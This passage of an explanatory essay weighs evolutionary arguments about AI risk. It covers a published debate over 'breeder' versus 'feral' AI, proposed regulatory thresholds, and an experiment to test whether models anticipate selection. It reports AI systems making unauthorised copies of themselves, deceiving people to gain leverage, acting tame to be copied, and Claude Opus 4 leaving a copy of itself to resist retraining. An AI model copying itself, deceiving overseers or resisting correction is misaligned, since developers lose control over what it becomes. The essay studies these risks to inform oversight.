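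The comparison to breeding is a good answer to the claim that selection must produce selfishness, but it is less reassuring because the result depends on what breeders choose. In the example of the two companies, people choose deliberately in every round and the rule-breaking agent still spreads. Dog breeders had far more time to see their results, yet by selecting for looks they produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe.

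Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that highly capable AI systems could be a grave danger if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels examined that case in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). They distinguish the breeder scenario, which Harris's model covers, from the ecosystem scenario, in which people lose control of selection. They expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because AI systems can pass on acquired traits and design improvements.

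Design therefore supports opposite conclusions in the two papers. Boudry and Friederich argue that it makes evolution less Darwinian and so weakens the case for selfish machines. Müller and his co-authors argue that it makes evolution faster and so leaves people less time to react. Both can be right, because a process may be less Darwinian than the evolution of wolves and still be more dangerous, particularly if the AI systems are the designers.

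### How close is uncontrolled evolution?

Boudry replied in July 2026 with a letter, *Domesticated, Not Feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought *Evolvable AI* had overstated how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make four main arguments in *Reply to Boudry*.

They begin by arguing for precaution. Because some AI experts think human society could collapse, they conclude that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. This goes further than the principle they quote from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which uncertainty is no reason to postpone *cost-effective* measures. A rule based only on the worst case can't help a regulator choose between a cheap safeguard and a ruinously expensive one.

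They also argue that breeding itself can go wrong, which is their best point against the domestication analogy. People can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, and behavioural tests are poor at finding rare failures. If an agent fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Once customers give its copies a million tasks a day, the failure will occur about once a day. Dog breeders seldom face this problem, since one bad dog does limited harm. They add that making AI systems more useful tends to make them harder to control.

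The third concern Müller and colleagues raise is deception. Boudry had suggested that deceptive behaviour comes from training, not evolution. They reply that its origin makes little difference, because an AI system that can deceive people has leverage over them and could use it to gain the ability to reproduce. That would turn a population bred by humans into an ecosystem.

Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is close, citing experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit prompting and made unauthorised copies of themselves. "Unauthorised" is misleading for the second result, from Palisade's test, because the researchers told the models to copy themselves and built the network for that purpose. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution, but they think it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. On the evidence so far, Boudry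 is right that people still do most of the selecting. But the rise from 6% to 81% in a year is a reason not to rely on that for long, because it concerns an ability that the ecosystem scenario requires.

The two sides also disagreed over a comparison with COVID-19. *Evolvable AI* warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Müller and colleagues agree with Boudry that the virus had evolved in animals before it reached people, whereas AI may be only at the first steps. They say they meant that scientists already knew the routes such viruses take to humans, and that stricter regulation could have restricted those routes in time.

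### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem useful but too vague for regulators to apply. They propose that an assessment should look for five properties in the whole system around a model:

1. It can create instances or copies autonomously.
2. Prompts, memories, tools, code or policies persist from one instance to the next.
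3. Something varies them, such as rewriting, further training or merging.
4. Rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales or survival select among them.
5. The system has access to an outside environment, such as a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Such an agent already persists and varies, but it is not described as copying itself. They would require developers of high-impact agents to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools, merged models and other inherited parts. They would also prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require tests of whether an agent still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

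These rules are clear enough to audit, but none refers to a quantity that could rise or fall. Two numbers from population biology would make the thresholds easier to measure. One is the average number of copies that each copy makes without human approval. If it stays below 1, the population dies out unless people keep restarting it. The other is how much an inherited difference changes that average. Suppose agents with one set of notes leave 1.2 copies each and agents with another leave 1.1. After 50 generations, the first group will have grown about 78 times as much as the second, so even a small inherited difference would matter.

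Lineage records would let investigators estimate both numbers. Without these records, an investigator who found thousands of similar agents could not tell whether they had a common ancestor or whether thousands of users had separately downloaded the same popular files.

### Foresight in the breeder and in the replicator

The dispute is about whether people control reproduction, with little attention to whether the thing that reproduces can reason about selection. In domestication, only the breeder has foresight. Wolves that tolerated people did not do so with their descendants' future in mind.

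| | Replicator without foresight | Replicator with foresight |
|---|---|---|
| People decide which copies to make | Dog breeding | An AI system that anticipates its developers' tests |
| Nobody decides for the population | Wild organisms | AI agents that plan their own copying |

The domestication argument is based on the upper left of the table. The fear of feral AI is usually based on the lower left, because people who hold it expect AI systems to acquire the drives of wild animals. Existing evolutionary models leave out the right-hand column. A breeder who keeps the tamest puppies gets tamer dogs because the puppies do not know the breeder's criterion. An AI system that knew the criterion could act tame in order to be copied, so control over reproduction would not guarantee control over the result.

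If Claude Opus 4's behaviour in the fictional retraining scenarios was foresight, it belongs in the upper right. The developers controlled what the next version would be like, and the model acted on what it expected them to do. In evolutionary terms, it tried to avoid being changed during transmission in a way it didn't want, by leaving an exact copy of itself elsewhere.

Researchers could study such foresight without letting anything spread. In one design, proposed here, instances of a model again write notes for their successors, but the experimenters keep only the shorter half of the notes in each generation. They tell the instances about this rule in half of the lineages and hide it in the others. If the notes shorten only because long ones disappear, the change should build up over several generations in both groups. If the informed instances write shorter notes in the first generation,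 before the experimenters have discarded any, they are anticipating the selection. A third group, told only that short notes are preferable, would help show whether the informed instances are reasoning about their descendants or just following a hint.
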